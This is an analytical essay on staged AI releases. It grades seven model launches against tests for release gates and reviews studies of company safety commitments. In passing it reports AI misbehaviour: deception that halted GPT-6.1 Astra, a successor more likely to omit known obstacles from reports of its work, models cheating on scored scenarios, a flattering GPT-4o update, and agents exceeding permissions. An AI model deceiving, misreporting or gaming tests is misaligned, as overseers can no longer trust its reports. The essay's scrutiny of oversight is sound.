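A delay that gives defenders time to make repairs is useful even if the developer mainly wanted publicity. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can often find out how it ran a release, so the following seven tests rely on that evidence.

| Test | What would fail it |
|---|---|
| The developer stated exit criteria beforehand | It gives only a date, or a condition too vague for outsiders to tell whether the model met it |
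| Evidence from one stage could stop the next | The developer goes ahead despite a bad result, or before it has the results |
| The boundary held | People outside the approved group get access during the stage |
| Someone without a stake in the launch could object | Everyone who can examine the model in time works for the developer or needs its permission to speak |
| The developer published the results | Outsiders cannot read what a stage showed by the time the next one begins |
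| The rule survived when it became costly | The developer weakens or drops the rule when it would get in the way of a launch |
| A way back existed, and the developer used it | The developer cannot withdraw the model, or finds a serious fault and leaves the model in use |

A developer's safety rule is tested only when a model's results conflict with the planned launch date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI faced this conflict. The company's draft framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. xAI may have had another reason for removing them, but it did so just after a model exceeded them, so its rule failed the test.

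### The comparison with drug trials

Drug companies also give a risky product to a few people before selling it widely. In the United States, a company must send its plan for the first human trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can forbid the trial. In phase 1, the company gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, it typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

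The company can abandon the drug after any phase, but the FDA decides whether to approve it for sale and can halt a trial under way. Many large trials have an independent committee that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. Companies generally also have to register the main outcome they will measure before they know the results, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards.

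Only about six or seven in 100 drugs pass all three phases of clinical trials, based on FDA estimates that about 70% get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3. AI developers, by contrast, have cancelled very few releases that they had already announced or scheduled. Their models may be safer than experimental drugs, or developers may drop bad models earlier, but the small number of cancellations gives outsiders less reason to believe that a bad result would stop a launch.

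The comparison with drug trials has limits. Patients in a phase 3 trial resemble the patients who will later take the drug, so their side effects are a fair guide to what others will experience. People who want to misuse an AI model do not volunteer for its first stage, so the developer has to pay testers to imitate them. A drug also stays the same after approval, while users can connect a model to new tools and developers can change its safeguards.

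AI developers may also have less time than drug companies. A patent usually stops competitors from selling the same drug, so a company can spend years on trials without a rival releasing it first. An AI developer may have only months before a competitor offers something comparable. AI developers could still name the deciding result in advance and let someone else judge it, as drug companies do, since neither step has to take years.

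### Seven releases compared

In the table below, a boundary passes if no breach has become public, which is a generous standard. "Unknown" means the public evidence does not settle the question or nothing happened to test it. The GPT-4o row covers the May 2024 launch, except for the last column, which covers the April 2025 update.

| Release | Criteria stated beforehand | Evidence could stop the next stage | Boundary held | Someone without a stake could object | Results published | Rule survived cost | Way back used |
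|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fail: no stopping point named | Fail: went ahead despite weak detectors | Pass: no known leak | Fail: partners needed approval to publish | Pass: two reports | Unknown: no firm rule to test | Fail: weights public |
| DALL-E 2 | Fail: no pass mark | Pass: face limits stayed until filters improved | Pass: no known breach | Unknown: outsiders' role unclear | Pass: misuse figures | Unknown: waiting list ended as rivals opened | Unknown: possible, no known use |
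| LLaMA | Fail: no condition for wider access | Fail: leak came before any decision | Fail: leaked in about a week | Unknown: no known outside review | Unknown: no known report on the stage | Unknown: leak overtook the rule | Fail: copies beyond recall |
| GPT-4o | Pass: risk ratings in framework | Pass: older version ready | Pass: no known leak | Unknown: outsiders' role unclear | Fail: system card almost three months late | Unknown: no known result required a delay | Pass: flattering update withdrawn |
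| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Fail: safeguards required, but no pass mark | Unknown: timing announced before safeguards were ready | Fail: outsiders got in through a vendor | Pass: UK institute tested it, briefly | Pass: repair totals and test results | Unknown: safeguards went from missing to ready in a week | Pass: 19-day suspension, on government orders |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fail: no public condition | Unknown: effect of government review unclear | Pass: no known breach | Pass: officials approved first customers | Unknown: no known account of the review | Unknown: preview lasted only 13 days | Unknown: possible, no known use |
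| GPT-6.1 Astra | Fail: deception could block it, but no pass mark | Pass: bad results ended the launch | Pass: no known leak | Unknown: outsiders' role unclear | Fail: failed tests not named | Pass: gave up October launch | Pass: customers kept GPT-6 Astra |

Counting how many tests each model passes would be misleading. GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra each pass four, but OpenAI squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of what testing found. The most important test is whether a result could stop the next stage. If none could, the developer is only following a schedule, however well it guards the boundary or reports its findings. GPT-4o passes this test only for its launch, since OpenAI released the 2025 update despite expert testers' doubts.

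Six of the seven releases fail on exit criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic named concerns such as deception and the quality of safeguards, but did not say how much deception was too much or how good the safeguards had to be. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can stop a release without a published threshold, but without one, outsiders have trouble judging whether the next model is better.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI had said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with further training to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz, says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Without scores for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders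 cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than that model or OpenAI accepted a lower standard.

GPT-5.6 Sol has the most unknowns. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government asked for the restricted preview so that it could assess the model's capabilities. Officials don't depend on the model's sales, but their assessment adds little to public trust while outsiders don't know what was tested or whether any result could have kept the model from the public.

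### How often companies keep their promises

The most direct attempt to measure compliance across many companies is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models or reported its safety tests. Two researchers separately gave each of 16 companies one point or none on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

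The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no such models and could score without doing anything. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

Companies made a promise closer to staged release at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled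 every part of the promise. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI later scored the 12 frameworks companies had published. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave vague phrases like "may consider" lower marks than firm promises. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks. The researchers had helped one company, G42, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

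Ten of the 12 companies score at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to release a model. The companies say much less about who could oppose the decision. Seven score 10% or lower on having anyone who can challenge management, and all 12 score zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and the companies' survey answers. The institute averaged their grades. The experts could weight the indicators freely, so the results are informed opinions more than measurements.

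| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

The three assessments measure different things, so these figures do not show a decline. Wang and colleagues credited a company for any adequate public evidence that it had done something, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies' written plans with those of a nuclear plant or an airline. A company can honestly claim to have kept most of its White House promises and still have a weak plan for stopping a dangerous release.

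The index does report a decline in one respect. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's cancellation in September is a counterexample, but the index doesn't cover it because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. For the same reason, the index omits the release of Fable 5, the government's intervention and Anthropic's decision in November to pause some releases.

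### What scoring documents cannot detect

A score based on public documents can underrate a company with good safeguards and a short policy, and overrate one that writes a detailed policy and ignores it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company given a zero may have acted without publishing what it did, and that seven of the eight White House commitments did not require publication. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring may also encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation.

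Scores rarely reflect whether a rule is good. A company can set its threshold so high that no model will reach it before causing harm, and still earn marks for having a threshold. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute's experts recommended ending executives' power to override the group.

It is harder still to find out what a company would have done if the results had been worse. None of the 30 White House indicators covers whether a company ever delayed a model because of a test, so a company could get a perfect score and still launch every model on the planned date. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they did differently because of a commitment, which would at least separate new precautions from things they were doing anyway.

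An auditor inside the company could learn more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that a company turn each promise into controls that a reviewer can check, as companies already do for financial reporting. For instance, a promise to test before release could become a rule that nobody can open public access until a named person has signed the test results. The reviewer could then look for the signature and its date. A signed record is much better evidence than a policy document, but it shows only that someone followed the procedure. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

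Another approach is to test the models themselves. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). In 25 scenarios where a model could cheat to get a good score, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for the tests itself and controls the findings. However, its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI board committee that can halt releases, and OpenAI's model came first. Buyers can use tests like these to see which product behaves better, but they can't learn from them about models a developer stopped or why it released the others.

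### Why profit and cost are both poor guides to motive

Without better evidence, people often judge a delay by whether the company gained or lost from it, but neither settles the matter.

Many real precautions are also good business, so a commercial benefit does not prove that a company is insincere. If every benefit counted against a company, it could show good faith only by taking precautions that hurt it. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, protected both OpenAI's customers and its reputation. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are equally useful whether or not Anthropic benefited from the publicity around Project Glasswing.

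Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all developers are cautious and would delay a risky model 80% of the time. If a delay brings useful publicity, the other half might delay 60% of the time. Someone who sees a delay should raise their estimate that the developer is cautious from 50% to 57%. The publicity benefit makes the delay weak evidence of caution, but the delay is still not evidence of insincerity.

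If the delay is expensive and brings no publicity, the less cautious developers might delay only 20% of the time, and the estimate would rise to 80%. An expensive delay is therefore better evidence, as long as a company with little concern for safety would have had no other reason to accept the expense. If such a reason would lead the less cautious developers to delay 60% of the time again, the estimate falls back to 57%, however much the delay costs.

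OpenAI had reasons besides safety to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. With both pending, releasing a model that exceeded its permissions could have hurt OpenAI far more than waiting, even though the cancellation looked commercially damaging because Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 the same day. A company that cared only about its legal position might have made the same decision.

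The cancellation is still just as useful, because the tests revealed a fault and the company acted on it, which is the purpose of a release gate. OpenAI's motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do when a model is reliable, profitable and dangerous, and no court or Senate committee is watching. One cancellation under pressure is little evidence of how the company would act then.

### How a sincere company can run a sequence that stops nothing

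A stage can give a developer reason to stop a release only if a dangerous model would produce different results from a safe one. If both would look fine, even a developer who studies the results honestly and acts on them can release a dangerous model.

Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use a model for a serious attack, and the developer first gives it to 1,000 people chosen at random. The chance that the group includes an attacker is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the first stage would probably pass without an attempted attack whether the model was harmless or extremely dangerous. Vetting the users makes an attempt even less likely, which makes the stage safer but also less informative about what would happen after public release. To find out, the developer would need skilled testers to play the attackers, with enough time and access to do it well.

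A stage can also mislead when the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured whether users liked it, so a worse version might have scored even better. Adding more users or running the trial longer would not have fixed this problem.

Even an informative result may not stop a launch if nobody decided beforehand what would count as bad. The launch can go ahead without anyone ignoring the evidence, because staff who have worked on a model for months may sincerely see each problem as small, fixable or no worse than in the last version. By then the company may also have told customers the launch date, reserved computing power and left itself no older model to offer instead.

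A developer can check for this weakness before relying on a release stage. It can run an earlier model with a known serious fault through the same tests and give the results to reviewers who don't know which model they are judging. If they approve it, the tests or the standards need to change. OpenAI could do this with the update that made its model flatter users, and Anthropic has said it will rehearse its internal review on earlier models. Outsiders would learn more about the review process from how often reviewers caught the faulty model than from another promise to take safety seriously.
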